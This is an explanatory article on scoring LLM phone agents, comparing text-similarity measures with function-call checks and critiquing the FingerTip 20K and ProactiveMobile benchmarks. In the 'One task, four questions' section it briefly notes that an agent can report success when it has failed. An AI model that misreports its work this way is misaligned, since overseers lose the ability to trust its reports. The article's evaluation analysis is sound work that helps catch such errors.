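# Scoring LLM agents by executable function calls or by text similarity

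## Two ways to score an agent's output

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that acts through software, usually by producing function calls. It can set an alarm, send a message or change a record in a database. A function call, which many developers call an API call or tool call, consists of a function's name and values for its parameters, in a form that software can run, such as `create_alarm(07:30)`. A function sequence is an ordered list of such calls meant to carry out one task.

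Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the agent's output. Most tasks come with one or more reference answers, which are outputs that the benchmark's designers consider correct. There are two broad ways to score an output against these references. Text similarity scores measure how close the output's wording is to a reference. The other approach checks whether the agent's function calls are the right ones, whether they can run, and whether they have the right effect.

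Research on proactive phone assistants, which suggest a task before the user asks, has used both methods. In *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the agent predict what the user wants in one sentence that includes the app's name and the desired result. In *ProactiveMobile*, Kong, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead require a sequence of functions chosen from a pool of 63. They object that a sentence is ambiguous and that a phone cannot execute it, and that the cosine similarity used in *FingerTip 20K* "ignores functional correctness and executability".

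Either way, a program has to compute the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes human grading as the gold standard for quality, but also as slow, expensive and often dependent on experts. A program can grade thousands of tasks after every change to the agent, and it applies the same rule each time. But somebody must define "correct" in advance in a form that a program can compute.

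### One task, four questions

Suppose a user wants this: "Set an alarm for 7:30 and tell Ana I leave at 8". For an agent that writes suggestions, that sentence can serve as the reference text. For an agent that produces function calls, the reference is `create_alarm(07:30)` followed by `send_message(Ana, "I leave at 8")`. We can ask four separate questions about an agent's output.

- Does it read like the reference?
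- Does it name the right calls?
- Does it run? This property is executability: the function sequence finishes without an error.
- Does it do the job? This is functional correctness: the sequence does what the task requires, however the agent wrote it.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A sequence of calls can run without errors but wrongly set the alarm for the evening. An agent can also report success when it has failed, so Anthropic separates the transcript, meaning everything the agent wrote and called during the attempt, from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

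### Scoring the wording

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that represent texts. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

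The oldest way to get the vectors is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, whose value is the number of times the word occurs in the text. Stanford NLP's *Queries as vectors*, a page from an online textbook on searching document collections, describes a text in this form as a "bag of words" because the counts don't record word order.

The alarm sentence splits at the spaces into twelve different words, so its vector has length √12. Changing 7:30 to 19:30 would make the alarm ring twelve hours late, but the new sentence also has twelve different words and shares eleven of them with the reference. The cosine is therefore 11 / (√12 × √12) = 11/12, or about 0.92. Swapping the two times raises the cosine to 1, because "Set an alarm for 8 and tell Ana I leave at 7:30" contains exactly the same words as the reference.

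Plain counts give "7:30" no more weight than "an". Search engines often correct for this by giving rarer words more weight. In a Stanford NLP example with an imaginary collection of a million documents, "insurance" occurs in 1,000 and gets a weight of 3.0, while "best" occurs in 50,000 and gets 1.3. Such weights would increase the penalty for a wrong time, but they would also increase the penalty for correctly writing 7:30 as "half past seven".

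The modern method replaces word counts with embeddings. A neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning near one another turns each text into a vector, and the cosine formula stays the same. Yang and colleagues use an embedding model trained for paraphrases and average its cosine with the edit-based score described next. An embedding can capture the similarity between "wake me" and "set an alarm", which word counts cannot. But its coordinates do not correspond to an hour, a recipient or any other parameter, and two sentences about alarms at different times are still close in meaning. How much a wrong time lowers the score depends on the model and can only be found by running it.

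Levenshtein similarity works on characters. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To get a score between 0 and 1, RapidFuzz's *levenshtein_normalized_distance* (2026), the documentation of a string-comparison library, divides the distance by the length of the longer string. Similarity is what remains:

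similarity(s, t) = 1 − distance(s, t) / max(length of s, length of t)

The reference sentence is 47 characters long, including spaces, and the version with 19:30 is 48. Turning the first into the second takes two edits, replacing the 7 with a 1 and inserting a 9, so the similarity is 1 − 2/48, or about 0.96. RapidFuzz also supports a variant in which a substitution counts as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion. The distance is then 3 out of a possible 95, and the similarity rises to about 0.97. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same edit weights.

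"Wake me at half past seven and let Ana know I'm leaving at eight" gets everything right, but it shares only the words "at", "and" and "Ana" with the reference. "At" occurs twice in the paraphrase, so the dot product is 4. The paraphrase's vector has length 4 and the reference vector √12, which makes the cosine 1/√12, about 0.29. The Levenshtein similarity cannot exceed 0.73, since at least 17 of the paraphrase's 64 characters must be insertions. Both measures give the correct sentence a much lower score than the one with the wrong alarm.

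Measures like these are still in everyday use. *Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes a score called ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an agent's final reply shares with the reference. The sample configuration sets the pass mark at 0.8. The 19:30 sentence would pass with about 0.92, and the paraphrase would fall far below the mark.

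The same toolkit offers an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output is correct or equivalent to a reference. The judge labels a reply valid or invalid several times, and the majority label is final. A judge can accept "half past seven" and reject 19:30, so it is far better suited to this pair of sentences. However, Anthropic notes that a judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, that it costs more than grading with code, and that developers need to calibrate it against human graders.

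### Scoring the calls

Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the reference under stated rules, and 0 otherwise. The rules for function sequences are usually strict. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* requires the agent to make the same calls in the same order, with none missing or added. LangChain, which publishes tools for building and testing agents, by default treats two calls as equal only if both the function and the parameter values match. In a typical near miss from Google Cloud's sample data, the agent gets every function name right but turns off `device_3` instead of `device_2`.

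Some scores are based only on function names, not values. They use three measures from document search. Let p be the number of distinct function names in the agent's output, g the number in the reference, and m the number that occur in both.

precision = m / p

recall = m / g

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (p + g)

Precision falls when the agent adds calls that the reference lacks, and recall falls when it leaves calls out. F1 is their harmonic mean. Stanford NLP uses the example of a search engine that returns every document to explain why F1 is not an ordinary average. The engine's recall is perfect, so its ordinary average is at least 0.5 however low its precision. Similarly, if a task needs two of the 63 functions in ProactiveMobile's pool, an agent that named all 63 would have an ordinary average of 0.52 but an F1 of 0.06.

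All three are set-based measures, as Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* notes, so the order of the calls does not affect them. If the sets contain only function names, repeated calls do not affect them either. An agent that created the 7:30 alarm five times and messaged Ana once would have a name F1 of 1.

Readers cannot tell from the label "F1" alone what a score counts. Kong and colleagues compute F1 on unordered sets of function names and ignore the parameters. They use it only for outputs that have already failed, to find the closest of several reference answers. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), a later paper on proactive phone agents, selects the reference by comparing the ordered names first and falls back on name F1. In both papers, an LLM judge considers the parameters when deciding whether the output succeeds.

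Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, the manual of another evaluation library, defines an F1 in which a call counts as a match only if its name and parameters are both right. With the alarm at 19:30, that F1 is 0.5, because one call matches, one is unexpected and one is missing. Name F1 for the same output is 1. For two correct calls and one extra, the manual mistakenly gives an F1 of 0.67, but its formula gives 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

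F1 is a form of partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for an output that is partly right. Other forms include prefix scores, which measure how far the agent follows the reference before departing from it. Ragas has a separate accuracy score that gives credit for each correct parameter, so a search call with two of its three values right receives 0.66. By default, that score drops to 0 if the calls are in the wrong order.

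### Five attempts at the alarm task

How these measures treat an actual mistake depends on what the functions do, so the example needs some assumptions.

- `create_alarm(time)` adds one alarm at a time on the 24-hour clock and leaves existing alarms alone. The time is required.
- `send_message(recipient, text)` sends the text at once. It requires both parameters.
- `delete_all_alarms()` takes no parameters and removes every alarm on the phone.
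- Neither of the two reference calls needs anything from the other.
- A call that lacks a required parameter causes an error and stops the sequence. Calls that finished earlier keep their effect.

The required final state is the phone as it was before, plus an alarm at 07:30 and one message to Ana with the text "I leave at 8". A final-state check compares the data or system state after the agent has acted with the required state. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent set the alarm or sent the message first. In the table, "name match" means the same function names in the same order, whatever the parameters.

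| Function sequence | Name match | Name F1 | Full exact match | Runs | Final state right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_message(Ana, "I leave at 8")`, `create_alarm(07:30)` | No | 1.00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| `create_alarm(19:30)`, `send_message(Ana, "I leave at 8")` | Yes | 1.00 | No | Yes | No |
| `create_alarm(07:30)` | No | 0.67 | No | Yes | No |
| `create_alarm(07:30)`, `send_message(Ana, "I leave at 8")`, `delete_all_alarms()` | No | 0.80 | No | Yes | No |
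| `create_alarm(07:30)`, `send_message(Ana)` | Yes | 1.00 | No | No | No |

Only the reversed sequence completes the task. Exact match gives it 0, the same score as the four failures, and name F1 gives it 1.00, the same score as the evening alarm and the message with no text. Running the calls catches only the missing text, since software will set an alarm for 19:30 without an error.

Name F1 also ranks the failures oddly. The agent that set the alarm but forgot to message Ana gets 0.67. The agent that did everything and then deleted all the phone's alarms, including any the user had set before, gets 0.80, although most users would surely prefer the first failure. The formula lowers the score for one extra function name, regardless of what that function does.

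Loosening exact match is a natural response to the reversed sequence, and the available tools offer several ways to do it. Google Cloud defines an in-order match, which requires all the reference calls in the right order but allows extra calls, and an any-order match, which also drops the order requirement. Of the five attempts, in-order match accepts only the sequence that deletes every alarm. Any-order match also accepts the reversed sequence. LangChain's subset mode requires only that the agent make no calls beyond those in the reference, so it would accept the lone alarm.

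Requiring a strict order is still better for some tasks. In LangChain's example, an agent must look up a policy before it authorises an action, so reversing the two steps is a failure. For agents in general, however, Anthropic calls checks on the order of tool calls "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

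Scoring function calls can still require comparing wording. The second parameter of `send_message` is free text, and every attempt in the table that supplies it copies the reference exactly. If the agent had written "Leaving at 8", Ana would have learned the same thing, but the call would fail under exact match or a final-state check that compares message texts character by character. Benchmarks with such parameters need a looser comparison for them, either text similarity or an LLM judge, and their scores are then subject to that method's errors.

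### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong output that the metric accepts, and a false failure is a right output that it rejects. Identifying either requires a standard independent of the metric, which for the alarm task is the final state. By that standard, exact match produces one false failure in the table (the reversed sequence) and no false passes. Name match also rejects the reversed sequence, and it has two false passes (the evening alarm and the message without text). A test that only checks whether the calls run has three false passes and no false failures.

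False failures can badly distort a benchmark's scores. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the model scored 95% after the benchmark was repaired and the program around the model was made less restrictive. Overly strict grading accounted for only part of the gap, since some task descriptions were ambiguous and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly.

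A graded score such as F1 or cosine similarity needs a cut-off to decide which outputs pass. Raising the cut-off is usually expected to reduce false passes but increase false failures. For the alarm sentences, however, any cut-off on word-count cosine low enough to accept the correct paraphrase, which scores 0.29, also accepts the wrong alarm, which scores 0.92.

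## FingerTip 20K: scoring suggestions by their wording

Yang and colleagues presented FingerTip 20K at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The data come from 95 people in mainland China who each spent a month recording what they did on their own Android phones. When they wanted to use the phone, they could open a recording app, write their intent in one sentence and pick a category for their location, such as "office" or "dining place". They then did the task while the app logged the screens and their actions. This produced 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, averaging about 11 steps each.

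The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, the agent has to predict the sentence the user wrote. It receives the user's profile (age, sex, occupation and so on), the time, the location category and up to 20 of the user's earlier intents. It can also receive the first few screenshots of the episode, but the main results use none. The prediction has to be in Chinese, like the users' sentences.

Each episode has a single reference answer, so some acceptable suggestions are inevitably marked wrong. Someone who orders a hamburger at noon might also have welcomed a suggestion to play music, but that suggestion counts as a failure. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 list several likely intents and accepted a match with any of its top three, its success rate rose from 7.2% to 11.1%.

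### From two sentences to a score

The scoring has four steps.

1. A small embedding model, paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, embeds the agent's sentence and the user's sentence. Their cosine similarity is S₁.
2. A program computes the Levenshtein similarity of the two sentences, S₂.
3. Both values go onto a scale from 0 to 1, and their average is the similarity score: Sim₁ = (S₁ + S₂) / 2.
4. Separately, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether the two sentences express the same intent. The share of episodes with a yes is the success rate.

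Each character carries more meaning in Chinese than in English, so a short edit can greatly change what a sentence means. For example, replacing 打开 with 关闭 in 在时钟应用中打开7:30的闹钟 ("turn on the 7:30 alarm in the Clock app") changes "turn on" to "turn off". This substitutes two of the sentence's 15 characters, so S₂ is 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87. Human annotators averaged a Sim₁ of 0.57 on this benchmark. The opposite instruction would score below that only if its S₁ were under 0.28, which is very unlikely for two sentences about the same alarm in the same app.

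### Where similarity and success disagree

The table lists the results without screenshots, sorted by similarity. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on either 1,000 or 16,000 episodes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and its rank determines how many. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

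| Predictor | Similarity (Sim₁) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.57 | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, 16,000 episodes, rank 64 | 0.55 | 26.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, 16,000 episodes, rank 4 | 0.52 | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, 1,000 episodes, rank 64 | 0.50 | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, 1,000 episodes, rank 4 | 0.49 | 9.7% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max | 0.39 | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 7.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.33 | 6.9% |
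| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0.31 | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.25 | 4.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.25 | 3.1% |

The two measures rank the six models without fine-tuning almost identically. Only Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B swap places, because of a single episode out of 1,000. Both scores also fell when Yang and colleagues withheld the user profile, the location or the time from GPT-4.1, and both fell most without the time.

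Similarity and success rate start to disagree once fine-tuned models are included. Qwen-QVQ-Max has a similarity of 0.39 and succeeds in 12.8% of episodes. The rank-4 model trained on 1,000 episodes has a higher similarity, 0.49, but succeeds in only 9.7%. Only the two models fine-tuned on all 16,000 episodes beat Qwen-QVQ-Max on both measures, although Yang and colleagues write that their fine-tuned models do so without making this distinction.

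Learned phrasing could explain the reversal. A model trained on 1,000 sentences by these users can pick up how they write, such as their word order and how they refer to apps, and its wrong guesses will then resemble the reference more closely. Yang and colleagues did not test this, though they could have rewritten both models' predictions in a common style and scored them again. Another of their experiments fits the explanation. They removed four categories of intent from the training data and tested the resulting model on those categories. Its similarity was 0.51, the same as on the full test set, while its success rate was 15.2% instead of 19.9%. However, that test had only 99 episodes, so the gap in success rate amounts to about five episodes.

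GPT-4.1 shows a similar reversal without any fine-tuning, so phrasing can't fully explain it. With 20 past intents and no screenshots, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 on similarity and succeeded 7.2% of the time. With three screenshots and no past intents, it scored 0.45 and succeeded 4.3% of the time, even though it had none of the user's own sentences to imitate. This is probably because the first screenshot usually shows which app the user chose, and a suggestion that names the right app shares more text with the reference even if it gets the purpose wrong.

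Averaging alone can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent scores 0.49 on each of ten tasks and never finds the right intent. Another gets one task right with a score of 0.95 and scores 0.33 on each of the other nine. The second agent is the only one with a success, but its average is 0.39, lower than the first agent's 0.49.

Models with the same similarity score can therefore have very different success rates. GPT-4.1, given three screenshots and a summary of the user's most relevant past intents, scored 0.55 and succeeded in 13.8% of episodes. The best fine-tuned model also scored 0.55 but succeeded in 26.0%.

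A later system passed the human similarity score. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrieved intents that users had written in similar situations and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B as candidates. With two screenshots, the system reached a similarity of 0.61 and a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 0.57 and 30.3% for people, although the human figures come from a subset of 400 episodes and the conditions were different. Working from users' own sentences gives an agent an advantage when the score measures wording.

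The success rate is also imperfect, because it consists of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, and Yang and colleagues report no comparison of those verdicts with human ones. But DeepSeek-V3 is asked to judge whether the two sentences express the same intent, which is what matters here.

### What sentence embeddings miss

Anyone can calculate by hand how an edit changes the Levenshtein half of the score, but finding out how it changes the embedding half requires experiments. Researchers ran several in 2025 and 2026. None of these experiments scored FingerTip's sentences, but some included models closely related to its embedding model.

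*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. A model passes if the question's vector is closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong answer's. Across 13 models and various number formats, the average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. MiniLM-L6, a smaller relative of FingerTip's model, scored at chance. This test is harder than detecting that two times differ, because the model has to capture that 20 is more than 15 and 5 is not.

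Opitz and Michail (2026) used a more direct test in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. They embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had more similar vectors. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 100 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. The best of 24 models scored 50.3. A larger model from the same multilingual paraphrase family as FingerTip's scored 25.8, the second-lowest result. In two models they examined closely, 2.5 meters was more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. They also trained a small regression to find any useful dimensions that plain cosine might hide, but this raised the average tau by only 3 points.

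The evidence on names and dates is thinner and comes mostly from developers of semantic caches. These systems store answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one, so a false pass gives the user the answer to a different question. *SemanticALLI* (2026) gives the example of "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel", which have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 although DDA and GA4 refer to incompatible ways of attributing revenue. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports that business questions differing only in the time period often score above 0.95. In its test set, all 146 questions for which reusing a stored answer would have been wrong passed the embedding filter, but further checks then rejected them.

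A stricter cut-off reduces errors, but it also lets a cache answer far fewer queries. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a cut-off of 0.80 gave an error rate of 34.3% on short search queries and 11.4% on chat prompts. Raising it to 0.99 reduced the error rate on search queries to 1.37%, but the share of queries the cache could answer fell from 85.6% to 10.9%.

Embedding models can place a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine models on the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight models placed the first headline closer to a negated version of itself than to the second headline, and the ninth gave a tie. This example is worse than average. Over a large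 set of pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation in about 23% of cases. The figure was 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

For *Sentence Smith* (2025), Li, Michail and colleagues built a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element and writes the result as a new sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". They then compared the original with the altered sentence and with a genuine paraphrase. Across 29 models, the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase for similarity to the original in 20.84% of role swaps, 29.17% of negations and 30.96% of antonym replacements.

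The English counterpart of FingerTip's model gave paraphrases a score of 0.95 out of 1 when they reused most of the original words and 0.63 when they did not.

It is less certain which changes are hardest to detect. In *ALEE* (2026), Michail, Psychias and colleagues extended the method to more than 275 languages by comparing a sentence in another language with its English original and with an altered version of that original. Negation was the easiest change to detect in all three of their datasets, and role swaps were harder. The two studies used different models and filters, so neither ranking necessarily holds for Chinese phone tasks.

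*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) offers an explanation for many of these results. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words replaces nearly all of the original ones. In Frias's examples, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original and a full restatement about 6%. A measure sensitive to wording will therefore tend to score the reversal higher.

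Frias also tested a working safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should" were among the worst cases. An off-the-shelf tool that grades answers by cosine similarity, with a default pass mark of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

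Embeddings carry some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same number of words in common with the original, the two strongest models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type per task and one annotator, but the result suggests a better embedding model would improve a score like S₁. No single cut-off worked well even for the strong models, because the best cut-off depended on how much wording the two texts shared.

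Averaging the embedding score with Levenshtein similarity does little to fix this, because both halves of Sim₁ stay high for the same small edits. This probably mattered less for the models in the table than their more basic mistakes. They usually failed to find the user's intent at all, and similarity is better at separating different topics than different times for the same alarm. These weaknesses will matter more as agents improve and their remaining errors become smaller.

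### Edit distance as a measure of habit

In the second track, the agent is given the user's instruction and has to carry it out on a real phone. It also receives a record of how the same user did a similar task before. Researchers check by hand whether the phone ends up in the state the instruction requires, and the success rate is the share of tasks where it does. An agent automatically fails a task if it takes more than 2.5 times as many steps as the user did.

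A second score measures whether the agent works the way this user does. Each attempt is a sequence of actions such as clicks, scrolls and typed text. Let S_I be the Levenshtein similarity between the agent's sequence and the user's. Let S_II be its similarity to the sequence of a different type of user, for instance someone from another age group, who had a similar intent. Then

Sim₂ = S_I / S_II

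A value above 1 means the agent's actions are closer to this user's than to the other person's. They may still be far from both, since 0.60 / 0.50 and 0.12 / 0.10 both give 1.2.

Sim₂ does not measure whether an agent completed the task, so the agent with the higher Sim₂ may fail far more often. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate screens, had the highest success rate, 38.5%, but a Sim₂ of 1.06. The fine-tuned model with the highest Sim₂, 1.42, completed 15.5% of the tasks.

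There is some evidence that Sim₂ measures what it is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues asked the original users to rate how well four models' action sequences matched their habits, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. The average rating, on a five-point scale, rose with Sim₂ across all four models, from 2.42 for the model with a Sim₂ of 0.95 to 3.35 for the model with 1.21. Four models is a small sample, but Sim₁ and the DeepSeek-V3 judge were not checked against human opinion in this way.

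### The case for text similarity

Computing text similarity takes only a small embedding model and a string comparison, and the same pair of sentences gets the same score every time. BLEU and BERTScore, which also compare an output with a reference text, need far less compute than a large model used as a judge. But the reference texts can take a lot of work to collect. Yang and colleagues needed 95 people and a month to collect theirs.

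Scoring by wording also needs no list of functions. The users in FingerTip 20K used 506 apps, and a benchmark based on function calls would have to define functions for everything they did in them or leave some of it out. Some useful suggestions don't correspond to any function. For example, "Leave ten minutes early, the road to the station is closed" is advice for the user to act on, so the objection in *ProactiveMobile* that a phone cannot execute a sentence matters little here.

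A graded score also helps when nearly every attempt fails. If two agents succeed in 3% and 4% of episodes, the success rate can barely distinguish them, while similarity uses information from every prediction. Similarity also broadly tracks meaning. In all the embedding models that Cao tested, it rose with human ratings of how alike two sentences were. It is therefore reasonable for comparing versions of one agent that receive the same inputs and write in the same style, but it is a poor basis for comparing a fine-tuned model with one that was never given the users' sentences, or for deciding whether a particular suggestion is right.

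Another early option was to train a model to judge suggestions. ProactiveAgent, a benchmark for desktop assistants that Lu and colleagues published in 2025, uses such a model, called a reward model, to rate each suggestion yes or no, so the agent's wording does not have to resemble a reference sentence.

The benchmark also tests whether an assistant should suggest anything at all, which FingerTip 20K does not. FingerTip's users recorded an episode only when they wanted something, so silence is never correct there. In ProactiveAgent's test data, according to Liu and colleagues, silence is acceptable for about 51% of events, and every suggestion is wrong for about 14%. The benchmark reports an F1 score in which false alarms lower precision and missed opportunities lower recall. Without help, Qwen3-8B had a recall of 99% but a precision of 15%, as one would expect from an assistant that interrupts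 almost constantly. A similarity score computed only on episodes with a known intent could not have revealed that problem. However, a trained judge can also make mistakes, and developers cannot trace them by hand as they can with an edit distance.

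## ProactiveMobile: scoring suggestions as function calls

Kong and colleagues, most of whom work at the phone maker Xiaomi, presented ProactiveMobile at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They object that cosine similarity does not measure whether a suggestion is correct and executable. They also criticise FingerTip 20K for giving each situation a single correct answer, because people differ in which suggestions they would welcome.

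The criticism of the metric leaves out the LLM-judged success rate that Yang and colleagues also report. ProactiveMobile's main score also comes from an LLM judge, but that judge compares function sequences instead of sentences.

### From a situation to a function sequence

Each of the 3,660 test tasks describes a moment in someone's use of a phone. The agent receives a user profile, the state of the device (such as battery, location and notifications), outside information such as the weather and the date, and the user's most recent actions. Those actions appear as screenshots in 1,832 tasks, with about eight per task, and as text in the other 1,828. The agent must answer with a sequence of functions from a pool of 63, or with an empty list if it should make no suggestion.

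One of the functions, `book_transport`, requires a type of transport, a starting point and a destination. The departure time, the number of passengers and the booking platform are optional. A valid call must therefore include the starting point, which a written suggestion to take a taxi to the airport can leave out.

Each task has one to three accepted answers, and the agent's output needs to match only one. Screenshot tasks have 2.0 accepted answers on average and text tasks have 1.5. The answers average one call each, counting empty ones, so most tasks test the choice of function and its parameters rather than the ordering of several steps.

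Language models wrote most of this material. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 invented a user profile, device state and outside circumstances to fit a series of phone actions. Six models then proposed 30 things the user might want next, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped the proposals and kept the three with the widest support. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into function calls. After automatic checks and a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 trained annotators spent four months checking and correcting the data, at a total cost of $210,000. Three annotators looked at each item, which entered the dataset only if at least two agreed.

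An accepted answer in ProactiveMobile is therefore one that several models expected the user to want and reviewers found reasonable. In FingerTip 20K, the reference is what a real user wrote before doing the task. Allowing three answers reduces false failures in ProactiveMobile, but an agent that correctly predicted a real person's next step could still fail if the models had not proposed it.

Kong and colleagues released a slightly different dataset from the one in their paper. It has 3,658 tasks and 61 functions, because they merged functions with overlapping meanings and removed unused ones. Scores on the released data may not be exactly comparable with the published results.

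### How the scoring works

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, compares the agent's function sequence with the accepted answers. If it finds the sequence functionally equivalent to any of them, the task counts as a success. The success rate is the share of tasks that succeed.
2. If the judge finds no equivalent answer, the task fails. A program then selects the accepted answer with the highest name F1 as the closest one.
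3. The program compares the output with the selected answer. Name accuracy is the share of tasks in which both contain the same function names in the same order. The program also computes precision, recall and F1 on the sets of names. None of these scores considers parameters.
4. For tasks where the agent should have stayed silent, the program calculates how often it acted anyway:

false trigger rate = tasks with an unwanted action / tasks where no action was due

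A judge is useful here because the functions accept parameters written in more than one way. For example, `book_transport` accepts a departure time as a full date and time or as a phrase such as "09:00 tomorrow morning".

Kong and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts 98% of the time. They do not say how many verdicts they compared, or give separate figures for passes and failures. Most outputs fail, so even a judge that rejected everything would usually agree with the experts. For a model that succeeds in 20% of tasks, it would agree 80% of the time. If the 2% of verdicts that differed from the experts' were all false passes, a reported success rate of 21% would correspond to a true rate of 19%.

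FingerTip 20K has no metric like the false trigger rate. The rate means little on its own, because an agent that never suggests anything has a false trigger rate of 0%.

### Three metrics, three rankings

The table gives results from the May 2026 version of the paper. The two models marked "fine-tuned" were trained on ProactiveMobile's training set of 8,876 examples. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

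| Model | Success rate | Name accuracy | Name F1 | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 20.82% | 45.25% | 50.88% | 13.76% |
| o1 | 17.02% | 54.18% | 61.46% | 14.09% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 13.47% | 29.51% | 39.46% | 46.91% |
| GPT-5 | 11.37% | 34.99% | 52.15% | 39.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.62% | 32.38% | 43.90% | 74.98% |
| GPT-4o | 6.60% | 22.16% | 37.37% | 65.32% |
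| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% | 4.02% | 4.50% | 67.62% |

The main results in earlier versions give different success rates: 19.15% for the fine-tuned Qwen model, 15.71% for o1 and 7.39% for GPT-5. The name accuracies and F1 scores did not change between versions, so they may not come from the same runs as the newer success rates.

The fine-tuned Qwen model has the highest success rate, but o1 beats it by nine points on name accuracy. On F1, the Qwen model falls behind GPT-5 as well.

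GPT-5 rises under F1 because F1 gives partial credit. On screenshot tasks, GPT-5 produced the right sequence of function names 25.5% of the time, but its F1 was 47.5%. Its recall (53.1%) was higher than its precision (46.4%), which suggests that it often named the right function but added others that were not in the accepted answer. The fine-tuned Qwen model got the full sequence right more often (33.7%) but had a lower F1 (40.9%).

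Wrong parameters may not fully explain the remaining differences. The fine-tuned Qwen model names the right functions in 45% of tasks and succeeds in 21%. But the two metrics apparently treat silence differently, so these figures may not mean that the model fills in the parameters wrongly in more than half of the tasks where it names the right functions.

### How the metrics treat silence

When no action is due, the accepted answer is an empty list. An agent that suggests nothing also returns an empty list, so the two sequences of function names match and name accuracy counts the task as correct.

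F1 becomes zero divided by zero when both lists are empty. Kong and colleagues do not specify a score for that case, but their results imply that correct silence earns credit. *Perceive Before Reasoning*, the follow-up paper, reports that a model stayed silent on 1,235 of the 1,828 text tasks and was right in 87% of those cases, so at least 58% of text tasks accept silence. On text tasks, o1 rarely acts when it should stay silent, with a false trigger rate of 6.56%, and its average F1 is 72.09%. It could not have reached that average if correct silence scored 0.

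The success rate seems to count only some of the cases where a model correctly stays silent. The follow-up paper classifies 1,250 of the 3,660 tasks, or 34%, as needing no suggestion. One version of the fine-tuned Qwen model has a false trigger rate of 2.06%, so it must have stayed silent on nearly all of them. If each of those counted as a success, its success rate would be at least 32%, but Kong and colleagues report 8.02% and do not explain the difference.

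This makes the gap between 45% and 21% hard to interpret. Some of it probably comes from wrong parameters, and some from cases where the agent suggests nothing, which count as correct only under name accuracy. An agent that never suggested anything would have a name accuracy of at least 34%, about the same as GPT-5's 34.99%. Separate scores for the tasks that called for an action would show how well each model chooses one.

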